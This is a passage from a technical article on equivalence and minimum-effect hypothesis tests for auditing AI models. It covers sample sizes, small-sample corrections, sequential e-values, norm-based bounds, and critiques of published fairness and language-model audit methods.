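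n = s² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (Δ − |θ|)² = 25 × 6.18 / 0.25 ≈ 619 pairs.

In general, the formula adds the normal quantile for 1 − α to the normal quantile for the desired power. When θ is zero, the second quantile is calculated using half the permitted miss rate. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) makes the same adjustment when θ is zero and uses the result as the starting point for an exact computer search.

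The required sample grows quickly as the true effect approaches the tolerance. If the true effect is 0.9 points, the auditor needs about 15,500 pairs. If it is exactly 1 point, no sample is large enough, because the chance of a pass should stay at or below 5% at any sample size. A firm that wants its model to pass with a small sample therefore has a reason to make the effect much smaller than the tolerance.

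Huang and Hooker give a similar formula, with the variance taken from a pilot sample or an earlier audit. Their version uses 0.842 whatever the true effect is. This works well when the effect is clearly nonzero, but it gives too small a sample for a perfectly neutral model, because the formula accounts for the risk of crossing only one limit and a neutral model can cross either. In the credit example, it gives about 155 pairs for a neutral model, and the actual power is then only about 60%.

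A poor guess at the standard deviation can be a bigger problem. If the true standard deviation is 7 points rather than the assumed 5, an audit with 214 pairs has about a 34% chance of passing a neutral model.

Pairing reduces the number of queries the audit needs. Without it, the auditor would score one random group of profiles as "male" and another as "female". For two independent groups, the primer *Equivalence Tests* gives the standard error as √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores themselves. If both are 15, the auditor needs about 3,850 profiles in each group, or 7,700 queries in total. The paired audit needs 428 queries because comparing each profile with itself removes the differences between applicants.

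The same principle matters when developers compress a language model to make it cheaper to run and want to show that its accuracy has not dropped. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates sample sizes for TOST from churn, the share of answers that change between the two versions. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives sample sizes that are wrong by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

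### Low power in small samples

TOST is criticized mainly because it rarely passes a model when the sample is small. With 100 pairs, a perfectly neutral credit model has only about a 28% chance of passing. With fewer than 68 pairs and a standard deviation of 5, it cannot pass, because the 90% interval is wider than the tolerance range. Statisticians call such a test biased, meaning that some acceptable models have a lower chance of passing than the 5% allowed for unacceptable ones.

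Some of this is unavoidable, since a small sample contains little information, but TOST also produces fewer false passes than the 5% it allows. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) explains why. Suppose the true effect is exactly at the upper limit, and by chance the sample mean is so low that the auditor wrongly rejects θ ≥ Δ. If the interval is wide, its lower end may fall below −Δ. The auditor then fails to reject θ ≤ −Δ, so the wrong rejection does not lead to a false pass.

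For a known standard error below Δ/1.645, *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives the exact probability of a false pass at the limit. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, it is

α − Φ(1.645 − 2Δ/SE).

This rises from zero at about 68 pairs to 4.1% at 100 and 5.0% at 214, where almost all of the allowance is used.

*Finite sample corrections for average equivalence testing* (Boulaguiem, Quartier and colleagues, 2024) introduces the α-TOST, which uses the spare allowance by raising the significance level of the two one-sided tests until the probability of a false pass is exactly 5%. With 100 pairs, the level rises to about 5.8% and the credit model's interval shrinks to (−0.49, 1.09), but the audit is still inconclusive.

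The correction changed the verdict in the paper's own example, which compared two antifungal creams on 17 pairs of pig skin samples. On a logarithmic scale, the tolerance was 0.223 and the observed difference was only 0.023, but the 90% interval extended to 0.250. The standard error was so large that the generic cream could not have passed ordinary TOST whatever the observed difference. The α-TOST raised the level from 5% to 7.48%, which lowered the upper end of the interval to 0.211, within the tolerance, so the cream passed.

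The correction uses an estimated standard error, so the 5% guarantee is exact only when the true standard error is known. Boulaguiem and colleagues simulated 10,000 settings and found a false-pass rate significantly above 5% in 0.9% of them, with a highest rate of 5.3%. They also tried widening the tolerance instead of raising the level, but this gave less power. For audits that measure several outcomes, *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) extends the α-TOST to account for the correlations between them.

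An older alternative, the procedure of Hauck and Anderson, gains power but can declare equivalence when a study is too weak to support it. The procedure uses the difference between the two p-values as its own p-value. In 1987, Schuirmann considered an imaginary study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which is far too weak to rule out a large effect in either direction. The procedure still gives 0.04 and declares equivalence. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study should have no chance of reaching that conclusion.

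The α-TOST controls the false-pass rate much better, but part of Schuirmann's objection still applies. At a 5% level, the method can in principle pass a model even when the standard error is more than ten times the tolerance. Suppose the standard error is known to be 2.5 points, as it would be with four pairs from the credit model. A model exactly at the tolerance then passes 5.0% of the time, as intended, but a neutral model passes only 5.4% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model is neutral.

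### When an auditor can buy more queries

In most model audits, a larger sample works better than a correction. The table shows the chance that a perfectly neutral credit model passes the test, assuming the standard deviation is known to be 5.

| Pairs | Ordinary TOST | α-TOST |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 13% |
| 100 | 28% | 33% |
| 214 | 80% | 80% |
| 619 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At 50 pairs, the correction raises the chance of a pass from zero to 13%, while adding another 164 pairs raises it to 80%. Boulaguiem and colleagues say that the correction is negligible in a study planned for high power, and recommend it when the data turn out noisier than expected. *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* gives theoretical support for this. It accepts the criticism of TOST in small samples, but proves that with a fixed tolerance no other test has greater power near the limit as the sample grows.

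Corrections matter more in drug research, where volunteers are expensive and studies are small. Some AI audits face similar limits. Auditors may have to conduct surveys, buy data or pay for expensive model services (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*). Running more queries also does not always increase the sample size. *Auditing a Moving Target* used 36 founder names, and asking the model about the same names again would not show how it treats other names. If an auditor cannot add names, a correction may be worthwhile, but the audit plan should specify it in advance.

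When queries are easy to run, an auditor can keep adding them until the model passes, which makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1 point, so that any pass is an error. If the auditor runs TOST after each of ten large, equal batches and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass is about 17%, not 5%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false pass is eventually almost certain. Huang and Hooker's protocol allows for more data after an Insufficient Information verdict. If the auditor then reruns the same test on the enlarged sample, the total risk of a false pass rises to about 8% with two equal batches.

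The simplest solution is to fix the number of pairs before the audit, using a pilot to estimate the standard deviation. An auditor who wants to check the results as they come in can use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null is true, so its probability of reaching 20 is then at most 5%. Koobs and Koning's version of TOST calculates one e-value against θ ≥ Δ and another against θ ≤ −Δ, and the model passes if the smaller one reaches 20. They also develop sequential versions, which keep the 5% guarantee even if the auditor checks after every batch and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

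## Testing whether the tolerance has been exceeded

A regulator who wants to fine a lender has to reject the norm-bounded null, which is |θ| ≤ Δ for the signed mean. The significance level then caps the chance of accusing a lender whose model is within the tolerance.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, calls this test a minimum-effect test, while *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) calls it "tolerant testing". *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) credits Murphy and Myors with developing minimum-effect tests for the general linear model in 1999. The same kind of null hypothesis can also cover a whole function of effects, as in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024).

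### Calibration at the tolerance

The norm-bounded null covers every model from those with no effect to those with an effect of exactly Δ, the tolerance. The auditor does not know which of these models is the true one, so the cap on false accusations has to hold for all of them. Checking the cap for an effect of exactly Δ is enough, because an acceptable model with that effect is the most likely to produce a large difference by chance. Statisticians call this case the least favourable point.

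At the 5% level, the auditor therefore rejects the null if

m − 1.645 × SE > Δ or m + 1.645 × SE < −Δ.

Huang and Hooker use the same rule for their Fail verdict. Either condition is enough for a rejection. Unless the standard error is large compared with the tolerance, the two tests need no correction, because a model with a true effect of +1 point has almost no chance of producing a mean far below −1.

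With 1,000 pairs, the credit audit has a standard error of 0.158 points, so the observed mean must exceed 1.26 points in either direction to show that the tolerance has been exceeded. If the model's true effect is 1 point, this happens in 5% of audits. The rate falls to 1.1% for a true effect of 0.9 points and to less than one in a million for 0.5 points.

### Why a model that escapes rejection has no certificate

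With 100 pairs, the test rejects only if the observed mean exceeds 1.82 points. It misses a model with a true effect of 1.5 points in 74% of audits, and one with a true effect of 2 points, twice the tolerance, in 36%. With 25 pairs, it misses the 2-point model in 74% of audits, whereas the ordinary test of a zero effect would miss it only about half the time. The norm-bounded null therefore gives a lender with a bad model even more reason to prefer a small sample, so a regulator that relies on this test should set the sample size itself.

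Non-rejection does rule out some effects, though usually only large ones. If the auditor does not reject, the observed mean is at most Δ + 1.645 × SE. A true effect of Δ + 3.29 × SE would produce a mean that low in only 5% of audits, so non-rejection is good evidence that the effect is smaller than that. This bound is about 2.6 points with 100 pairs and 1.16 points with 10,000. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* gives a general version of this argument. When a gap separates the two hypotheses, a test that keeps both error rates below 5% still does so after the null and the alternative are swapped. An auditor can therefore use a non-rejection to certify that the effect is within a tolerance, but only a looser one than the audit plan specifies.

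Some published procedures skip this step. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test whether every group's disparity is exactly zero, and "issue a certificate of fairness" if the data do not reject that hypothesis. Under this rule, the credit model would get a certificate after 100 pairs but not after 10,000, even if the observed mean were the same. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, published later that year, three of these four researchers use "certification" to mean a proven violation, which a rejected null can support.

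### Certifying a violation

That later paper, by Tang, Xie and Zhu, concerns group disparity. Let M be a measurement on each person, such as 1 if the model labels the person high risk and 0 if not. The disparity, ε, is the average of M in one group minus a reference value, such as the average in another group. The hypotheses are

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀,

where ε₀ is the tolerance.

The test uses empirical likelihood, a method that does not assume a bell curve or any other shape for the data. It gives each of the n observations a probability pᵢ and asks how far these probabilities must move from equality to make the disparity equal some value ε:

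L(ε) = the largest possible value of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where the probabilities sum to 1 and the weighted data have disparity ε. The product is largest when every pᵢ is 1/n, and the disparity is then the observed one, ε̂. The further ε is from ε̂, the more uneven the weights must be and the smaller L(ε) becomes.

The constrained version compares the best fit within the tolerance with the best fit at any non-negative disparity:

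T = −2 log [ max L(ε) over 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ / max L(ε) over ε ≥ 0 ].

If the observed disparity is within the tolerance ε₀, the two maxima are equal and T is zero. If it is above ε₀, the likelihood within the tolerance is highest at ε₀, and T = −2 log [L(ε₀)/L(ε̂)].

Suppose a model labels 60 of the 100 people in a group high risk. The reference rate is 40% and the tolerance is 10 percentage points, so the observed disparity is 20 points and the limit corresponds to a rate of 50%. To bring the weighted rate down to 50%, the 60 people with the label share half the weight, at 1/120 each, and the other 40 share the rest, at 1/80 each. Then

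T = −2 × [60 × log(100/120) + 40 × log(100/80)] ≈ 4.03.

To judge whether 4.03 is large, the auditor compares it with the distribution of T at the least favourable point, where the true disparity is exactly ε₀. In large samples, the observed disparity then falls below ε₀ half the time, which makes T zero. The other half of the time, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution exceeds 2.71 with probability 10%, so T exceeds 2.71 with probability 5%. Because 4.03 is larger than 2.71, the auditor certifies a violation. An auditor who overlooked that T is zero half the time would use the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. This auditor would make false accusations only 2.5% of the time, but would also miss more violations.

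The auditor can also report a lower confidence bound, the smallest disparity that the test does not reject. In this example it is about 11.8 points, so the test would find a violation of any tolerance below that.

Because 2.71 is 1.645 squared, the procedure agrees in large samples with the simple rule based on the mean and its standard error. It does better in small, skewed samples. Tang, Xie and Zhu simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, about 38 per group, with a tolerance of 0.25. They combined each test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the expected share of flags that are false, and set that limit at 5%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.10 and the data were strongly skewed, the new test flagged 60% of the groups and a one-sided t-test flagged 28%. The two tests flagged similar shares when the data were bell-shaped.

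### The COMPAS analysis

Tang, Xie and Zhu applied the test to the reoffending tool COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, had defended it by arguing that a high-risk score is equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The analysis covered 2,174 Black and white defendants with scores of 5 or more out of 10. The disparity was the share of Black defendants in this set who reoffended, minus the share of white defendants who did.

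At the 90% confidence level, the lower bound on the disparity was 2.51 percentage points. High scores were therefore more often correct for Black defendants, which supports the narrower claim that they were no less reliable for this group. The audit certifies a violation of equal reliability if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points. Failing to certify a violation at 3 points is not evidence that the disparity is below 3 points.

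The resampling method developed in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gave a lower bound of 1.87 points. Tang, Xie and Zhu present their higher figure as a stronger certificate, but that claim calls for some caution because they use the same threshold whether the reference value is known or estimated. The reference value here is the reoffending rate of the white defendants in the data, and its sampling error would normally widen an interval and lower the bound.

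The supplement to the paper reverses the direction of the test for groups below the reference value. The null is −ε₀ ≤ ε ≤ 0, the statistic is zero unless the observed disparity is below −ε₀, and the test certifies a disparity when the upper confidence bound is below −ε₀. The main analysis uses this version to compare women with the average for everyone who had a high score. For white women under 25, the upper bound was −15.42 points, so a high score was correct much less often for them than average. For Black men under 25, the rate was at least 7.95 points above that of white defendants. Each bound has its own 10% error rate, with no correction for the number of subgroups.

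### Accepting more false alarms

Tang, Xie and Zhu also offer two "screening" versions of their test for auditors who are only deciding where to look more closely. Both versions split a group's data into halves and pair each observation in one half with an observation in the other. The difference within each pair gives one statistic and the sum gives another. The test uses the sum only if the estimated disparity exceeds the tolerance by a margin that chance would produce 8% of the time if the true disparity equaled the tolerance. The second version gives the sum more weight when this condition is met.

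The table gives results from the simulation with bell-shaped data. The first two numeric columns show how often an audit of 26 acceptable groups flagged at least one. The last two show the share of groups flagged when all 26 exceeded the tolerance.

| Test | False flag, no disparity | False flag, all groups at the tolerance | Flagged, 0.20 above | Flagged, 0.50 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained test | 0% | 5% | 12% | 91% |
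| First screening version | 23% | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Second screening version | 30% | 90% | 46% | 95% |
| One-sided t-test | 0% | 3% | 9% | 90% |

The second version finds far more small violations, but it nearly always wrongly flags at least one group in an audit where every group is exactly at the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu do not claim to control false flags when combining the screening versions with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

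The design has a more basic weakness. Both members of a pair come from the same group, so the difference between them averages zero whatever the disparity is. It contains no information about whether the group exceeds the tolerance, yet in large samples it sets off an alert by itself 5% of the time, even for a perfectly fair group. Tang, Xie and Zhu include this constant alert rate by design, as part of a less conservative test. But their own formulas suggest that a simpler method works better. In a large sample, the second version flags a group exactly at the tolerance 12.6% of the time. An ordinary one-sided test with its significance level raised to 12.6% has the same false-alarm rate there, and almost none for groups well inside the tolerance. It also catches more violations:

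| True disparity | Second screening version | Ordinary test at the 12.6% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error above the tolerance | 38% | 44% |
| 2 standard errors above the tolerance | 74% | 80% |

In the credit audit with 100 pairs, raising the test's significance level from 5% to 20% cuts the chance of missing a true effect of 1.5 points from 74% to 44%. A perfectly neutral model still has less than a 1% chance of an alert.

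### Who bears which error

The table compares TOST with the test of the norm-bounded null for the credit model, with a known standard deviation of 5. "Acceptable" is the chance that the model passes TOST, and "violation" is the chance that the auditor rejects the norm-bounded null.

| True mean difference | 100 pairs: acceptable | 100 pairs: violation | 1,000 pairs: acceptable | 1,000 pairs: violation |
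|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.4% | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 26% | under 0.1% | 94% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 64% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With 100 pairs, the choice of null hypothesis largely decides the outcome. If the regulator approves every model without a proven violation, it will approve a model with a true effect of 1.5 points 74% of the time. If it instead rejects every model that has not passed TOST, it will reject a perfectly neutral model 72% of the time. Weak evidence therefore harms applicants under the first policy and the lender under the second.

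With 1,000 pairs, the two policies agree on most models. With 10,000, they disagree more than 1% of the time only when the true effect is between about 0.8 and 1.2 points. The auditor needs about 619 pairs for an 80% chance of proving a violation when the true effect is 1.5 points, and a lender needs the same number for an 80% chance of proving compliance when the true effect is 0.5 points.

Which error is worse depends on what happens after the verdict, so more data cannot settle it. Cherian and Candès looked for groups whose false positive rate under COMPAS was more than 5 points above average, among 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They allowed 10% of their flags to be false because they reasoned that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. For certificates, they required all the confidence bounds to hold at once with 95% probability. The looser standard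 for flags is sensible when a flag only leads to further investigation. If a flag led directly to a fine, the regulator would have reason to apply the stricter standard to flags as well.

### Tests under the wrong name

A test's name does not reliably indicate its null hypothesis. If a model would pass with very little data, the test is not an equivalence test as drug regulators use the term.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses the name "equivalence test" for a test whose null hypothesis is that a difference is within a tolerance. The paper studies circuits, small parts of a language model that researchers believe carry out a particular task. Let p be the probability that a circuit scores better than the full model on a random input. The null hypothesis is |p − 1/2| < ε, with ε = 0.1, and rejecting it shows that the circuit and the model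 differ.

The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models beat the full model on only 3%, 7%, 10% and 24% of inputs. The test rejected all four, and those rejections are sound. A pass would be much weaker evidence, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference. On ten inputs, a circuit that beat the model only twice would pass, with a p-value of 0.18. To show with 80% power that a circuit's true rate of beating the model is within 0.1 of one half, a researcher would need about 214 inputs, even if the rate were exactly one half.

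The results table is also easy to misread, because a check mark is defined in the caption as a rejection of the null but is counted in the text as a pass on this test. The measure itself is flawed too, since a perfect copy of the model would always tie with the original and never score better, so p would be 0 and the null would be false.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) make the opposite mistake in *Relative Bias*, where they run an equivalence test but state the wrong null hypothesis. They compare the average bias score of one language model, μ_T, with that of several others, μ_B. They state the null as |μ_T − μ_B| < δ, but then run TOST and reject only if both p-values are below 0.05. Under the null as written, they would conclude that the model is biased exactly when the test shows that the average scores differ by less than δ.

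The interpretations of TOST in their appendix tables are correct. For example, on questions about US politics, the GPT-4o judge's average score for DeepSeek R1 differed from its average for the other models by 0.21 on a ten-point scale. The tolerance was 0.42 and the larger of the two p-values was 0.037, so the table lists the result as "Equivalent".

Arbabi and Kerschbaum label every failure of TOST "Potentially Relatively Biased", a label that an unbiased model could also receive if the set of questions were too small. The label fits in their data, where DeepSeek R1 on Chinese politics and Meta's chatbot on questions about Meta each failed under all three scoring methods. In all six cases the difference exceeded the tolerance by at least three standard errors, so a test of the norm-bounded null would have found a violation.

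## Bounding the effect across all inputs at once

Passing an equivalence test on the signed mean does not rule out large differences that cancel out across profiles. To rule those out, an auditor has to test a norm such as the root mean square. The null hypothesis is then ‖d‖ ≥ Δ, where d is the function that gives the difference for each profile. The test is simple if the auditor can switch the protected feature and the model is deterministic. It takes more queries if the model's outputs are random, and it is much harder if the auditor has only records of different people.

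### Deterministic models

If the model is deterministic, two queries reveal d(x) exactly. The root mean square is below Δ when the average of d(x)² is below Δ². Let q be the mean of the squared differences in the sample and SE its standard error. At the 5% level, the model passes if

q + 1.645 × SE < Δ².

One test is enough here, because a square cannot be negative.

For the credit model, q is 0.3² + 5², or about 25.09. Its standard error depends on how the differences are distributed. If they are normally distributed, their squares have a standard deviation of about 35.5, so the standard error is 3.55 with 100 pairs and 0.355 with 10,000. Taking the square root of each end of the 90% interval for q gives an interval for the root mean square, in points.

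| Pairs | Signed mean | Verdict | Root mean square | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.52 to 1.12 | Inconclusive | 4.39 to 5.56 | Fail |
| 10,000 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Pass | 4.95 to 5.07 | Fail |

With 10,000 pairs, the model passes on its signed mean but fails on its root mean square. Even 100 pairs are enough to show that it fails on the root mean square.

A good model may need few pairs to pass, because differences with a small root mean square vary little. If the differences are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.8, the usual formula gives about 40 pairs for 80% power. However, that formula treats q as normally distributed, and squares are skewed. A small sample often contains too few of the largest squares, which lowers both q and its estimated standard error. When the true value is exactly at the tolerance, a standard correction for skewness puts the chance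 of a false pass at roughly 10% with 40 pairs and 6% with 1,000. That chance can be much higher if only rare profiles have large differences.

The same method works for the mean absolute difference, with |d(x)| in place of d(x)² and Δ in place of Δ². It does not work for the maximum, because the maximum is not an average.

### Random outputs

Many AI systems, including most language models in ordinary use, can give different answers to the same question. For such a system, d(x) is the difference between the average outputs for the two versions of the profile. A single pair of queries gives a noisy estimate of d(x), D = d(x) + e, where the noise e averages zero.

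The noise cancels in the signed mean but not in the squares. If e has variance τ² for every profile, then

E[D²] = E[d(X)²] + τ².

If the random part of each score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two scores has a noise variance of 2 × 3.5² = 24.5. A model that ignores sex would then appear to have a root mean square effect of √24.5, or about 4.95 points.

So the credit model might be acceptable after all. Its observed differences have a variance of 25. If 24.5 of that is noise, only 0.5 is real variation between profiles, and the true root mean square is √(0.3² + 0.5), or about 0.77 points. The same mean and standard deviation can come from a deterministic model that fails badly or from a random one that is within tolerance.

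An auditor can separate the two cases by querying each pair twice. Let the two noisy differences for one profile be D₁ = d + e₁ and D₂ = d + e₂. Their product is

D₁D₂ = d² + d·e₁ + d·e₂ + e₁e₂.

If the two noise terms are independent, the last three terms average zero, so the product has an average of exactly d². The formula can also be written as

D₁D₂ = ((D₁ + D₂)/2)² − ((D₁ − D₂)/2)².

The first part is the square of the averaged difference, and the second estimates the noise that remains in it. The auditor applies the one-sided test to the products instead of the squares. Some products will be negative, and their average may also be negative if the model relies little on the protected feature.

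The correction removes the bias, but the products are very noisy. The auditor can reduce the noise by running more repeats of each profile and averaging the products over every pair of repeats for that profile. The table gives the approximate numbers needed for 80% power when the true root mean square is 0.77 points and the real differences follow a bell curve.

| Times the auditor queries each pair | Profiles | Total queries |
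|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,200 | 92,700 |
| 10 | 730 | 14,600 |
| 40 | 107 | 8,500 |

Forty repeats cut the number of queries by about 90%, but they cover only 107 applicants, who may not include anyone from an unusual group. A compromise such as ten repeats is safer when the auditor knows little about where the differences lie.

The repeats must be independent. If the provider stores answers and returns them when a question is repeated, D₁ and D₂ contain the same noise, and their product has the same bias as the square. A fixed random seed causes the same problem.

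### Records of different people

A regulator may have only a lender's past decisions. Each applicant then has one score, given under their actual sex, so the auditor never sees a paired difference. The auditor can instead estimate m₁(x), the average score of men with profile x, and m₂(x), the average score of women with that profile, and measure the distance between the two curves. This distance measures reliance only if x includes every other input the model used; otherwise, it also reflects group differences in the missing inputs.

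Holger Dette, a statistician at Ruhr University Bochum, and his co-authors have developed tests for such distances, many of them with drug trials in mind. In *Testing relevant hypotheses in functional time series via self-normalization*, Dette, Kokot and Volgushev (2020) use "relevant hypotheses" to mean hypotheses about whether a distance exceeds a threshold that matters in practice. Their main test has the null hypothesis that the distance is at most the threshold, and they swap the null and the alternative to get an equivalence test.

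Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, compare curves that show how two groups of patients respond to different doses. Their main method is a constrained bootstrap, which uses artificial data to work out how small the estimated distance could be by chance:

1. Fit a curve to each group and calculate the integral of (m₁ − m₂)² over the range of doses.
2. If the result is below the tolerance, fit the curves again under the constraint that the distance equals the tolerance.
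3. Generate many artificial data sets from the constrained curves, with as much noise as the real data, and recalculate the distance for each.
4. Declare equivalence if the real distance is below the 5% quantile of the artificial distances.

The second step places the artificial data at the edge of the null hypothesis, where a false pass is most likely. A simpler version of the test skips the artificial data and assumes the estimated distance is normally distributed.

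In simulations with 10 to 50 patients per group and a true distance equal to the tolerance, the bootstrap gave false passes in 4.8% to 6.4% of trials, and the normal version in 4.1% to 8.0%. Power was limited in the smallest trials. With 10 patients per group, the bootstrap passed identical curves 15% to 35% of the time, depending on the noise, compared with 73% to 98% with 50.

These tests give equal weight to every part of the dose range, whereas an auditor would normally weight profiles by how common they are among applicants. They also assume that each curve follows a formula with a few unknown parameters, which is plausible for the response to a drug's dose but much less so for a credit model with dozens of inputs. If the formula is wrong, a pass may not apply to the real curves.

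More flexible methods estimate the curves with fewer assumptions, which usually takes more data. The distance can be easier to estimate than the curves. Kutta, Dierickx and Dette (2021), in *Statistical inference for the slope parameter in functional linear regression*, prove this for a model whose inputs and outputs are whole functions. The error in their estimate of the slope shrinks more slowly than the usual rate of 1/√N, where N is the sample size, but the error in their estimate of the slope's squared distance from a reference value shrinks at 1/√N. The result depends on smoothness conditions that an auditor would have to justify.

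### The maximum and the area between curves

A small root mean square difference can hide a large difference in a small region. Dette and Tang (2021) prefer the maximum difference for this reason in *Statistical inference for function-on-function linear regression*. They also argue that it is easier to choose a tolerance for the maximum, because people can see that distance on a graph.

The maximum is harder to test because its sampling distribution depends on where the true maximum occurs. If the gap is largest at a single dose, the estimated maximum is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance that depends on that dose. If several doses tie, the estimate behaves like the largest of several correlated errors. To handle both cases, Dette and Kokot (2020), in *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data*, find all the points where the estimated gap is within a chosen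 distance of its maximum and bootstrap the errors at those points only. The analyst has to choose that distance.

The constrained bootstrap also works for the maximum, but it becomes conservative when the maximum occurs at more than one point. In the 2015 simulations, the false-pass rate at the tolerance was 2.8% to 5.9% when the maximum occurred at one dose, 0.8% to 2.3% at two doses, and 0.1% to 0.9% at three.

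One set of simulations allows a direct comparison of the norms, because a constant gap of 0.5 between the curves equaled the tolerance for both. The table shows the results with 50 patients per group at the lowest noise level. The last row gives results for an older method that in effect runs TOST at every dose and requires every test to pass.

| Test | False passes at the tolerance | Passes when the curves are identical |
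|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, constrained bootstrap | 5.7% | 98.4% |
| Maximum, constrained bootstrap | 0.3% | 45.7% |
| Maximum, TOST at every dose | 0.0% | 15.7% |

A bound on the maximum is a stronger claim, and these figures show how much harder it is to establish. They also show that running TOST at every dose wastes much of the information in the data.

Dette and colleagues applied the maximum test to data from 369 men and women with irritable bowel syndrome. The fitted curves for the two sexes differed by at most 0.178 on a pain score, and the tolerance was 0.35. The p-value was 0.078, so they could conclude that the curves were equivalent within that tolerance at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, even though the observed gap was only about half the tolerance.

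The area between the curves corresponds to the mean absolute difference. Sampling error can raise or lower the estimated area where the curves differ, but can only raise it where they coincide. The distribution of the estimate therefore depends on how much of the range the curves share, which the auditor does not know.

*Comparing regression curves* (Bastian, Dette and colleagues, 2023) presents an upper confidence bound that estimates this shared region. The bound was meant to fall below the true area 5% of the time, but in simulations it did so 32% to 38% of the time with 20 observations per group and about 15% of the time with 200. The true area equaled the tolerance, so each of these errors would have been a false pass.

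An ordinary bootstrap interval controlled the error rate, but with 50 observations per group it found identical curves equivalent in only 11.5% of trials. The rate was low because the bootstrap adds artificial noise to the fitted curves, and real noise has already inflated the distance between them. The constrained bootstrap raised the rate to 45.5%.

The best norm for detecting a difference depends on its shape. *Choosing the Right Norm for Change Point Detection in Functional Data* (Bastian, 2025) reports that the area-based test was the most powerful for differences spread over the whole range, and that the maximum-based test was better for narrow spikes, provided the data had few extreme values. An auditor certifying a model has less freedom to choose, because the norm determines what the certificate guarantees.

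### Why small tolerances cause false passes

Distances have an awkward property near zero, which is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose an auditor estimates the signed mean θ by m but tests its square, θ². The error in the square is

m² − θ² = 2θ(m − θ) + (m − θ)².

If θ is large compared with the standard error of m, the first term dominates and the error is approximately normal. As θ approaches zero, this normal term vanishes and leaves only the squared error, which is skewed and never negative. Statisticians therefore call the estimator degenerate at zero.

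An equivalence test has to be accurate when the true effect equals the tolerance, but the normal approximation is poor when both are near zero. The estimated standard error of m² is 2|m| × SE, where SE is the standard error of m. If m is too close to zero by chance, this estimate is too small as well, which makes the auditor overconfident just when a false pass is most likely.

The table shows the resulting false-pass rate for a test with a nominal level of 5%.

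| Tolerance ÷ standard error of m | False passes at the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 14.4% |

The first row is the credit audit with 10,000 pairs and the last is the audit with 100. An auditor interested only in the signed mean would avoid the problem by using TOST on m itself. This is not possible with a norm, because a function has no single sign. In the squared-distance test for curves, for example, the variance formula multiplies the gap at one dose by the gap at another, so the variance is zero when the curves coincide.

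Repeated queries avoid this problem. Each profile contributes one product, and the average of many independent products is approximately normal even if d(x) is zero everywhere, because the noise still varies. An auditor with records of different people can imitate this by splitting the data and estimating the function separately in each part, but Osom, Shojaie and Hudson (2026) warn in *A general nonparametric framework for testing hypotheses about function-valued parameters* that splitting lowers power.

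Osom and colleagues propose another solution, which is to multiply the function by a fixed set of weights and average the result. This gives an estimate that remains normally distributed when the true value is zero. They repeat this for many sets of weights and use the largest result as the test statistic. However, their test has a point null, so it can show that an effect varies between people but not that the variation is small.

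### Kernel tests and the triangle inequality

A bound on d(x) limits only the difference in average outputs. Suppose a model always gives the "male" version of a profile 60 points and gives the "female" version either 40 or 80 with equal probability. Both averages are 60, so d(x) is zero, even though only the female version's score depends on chance.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), one of two distances in Liu and Gandy's equivalence tests, compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two outputs are. If Y and Y′ are independent outputs from one distribution and Z and Z′ from the other, then

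MMD² = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(Y, Z)].

With a suitable kernel k, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. For example, let k be 1 when two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. Two "male" scores always match, two "female" scores match half the time, and a "male" score never matches a "female" one. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5.

The result depends on which outputs the auditor compares. Suppose switching "male" to "female" lowers half the applicants' scores from 60 to 50 and raises the other half's from 50 to 60. Both versions produce the same overall mix of 50s and 60s, so the MMD is zero even though every applicant's score changes by 10 points. To test reliance, the auditor would have to query both versions of each profile repeatedly and compare their output distributions profile by profile. Comparing outputs for real men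 and real women would measure group disparity instead.

Liu and Gandy's second distance, the kernel Stein discrepancy, compares a sample with a distribution whose formula the analyst knows. The squared estimates of both distances are approximately normal when the distributions differ and degenerate when they are the same. In simulations with 200 observations, the test based on the normal approximation gave too many false passes near the tolerance, especially when the tolerance was small. The MMD version had the same problem on images of handwritten digits.

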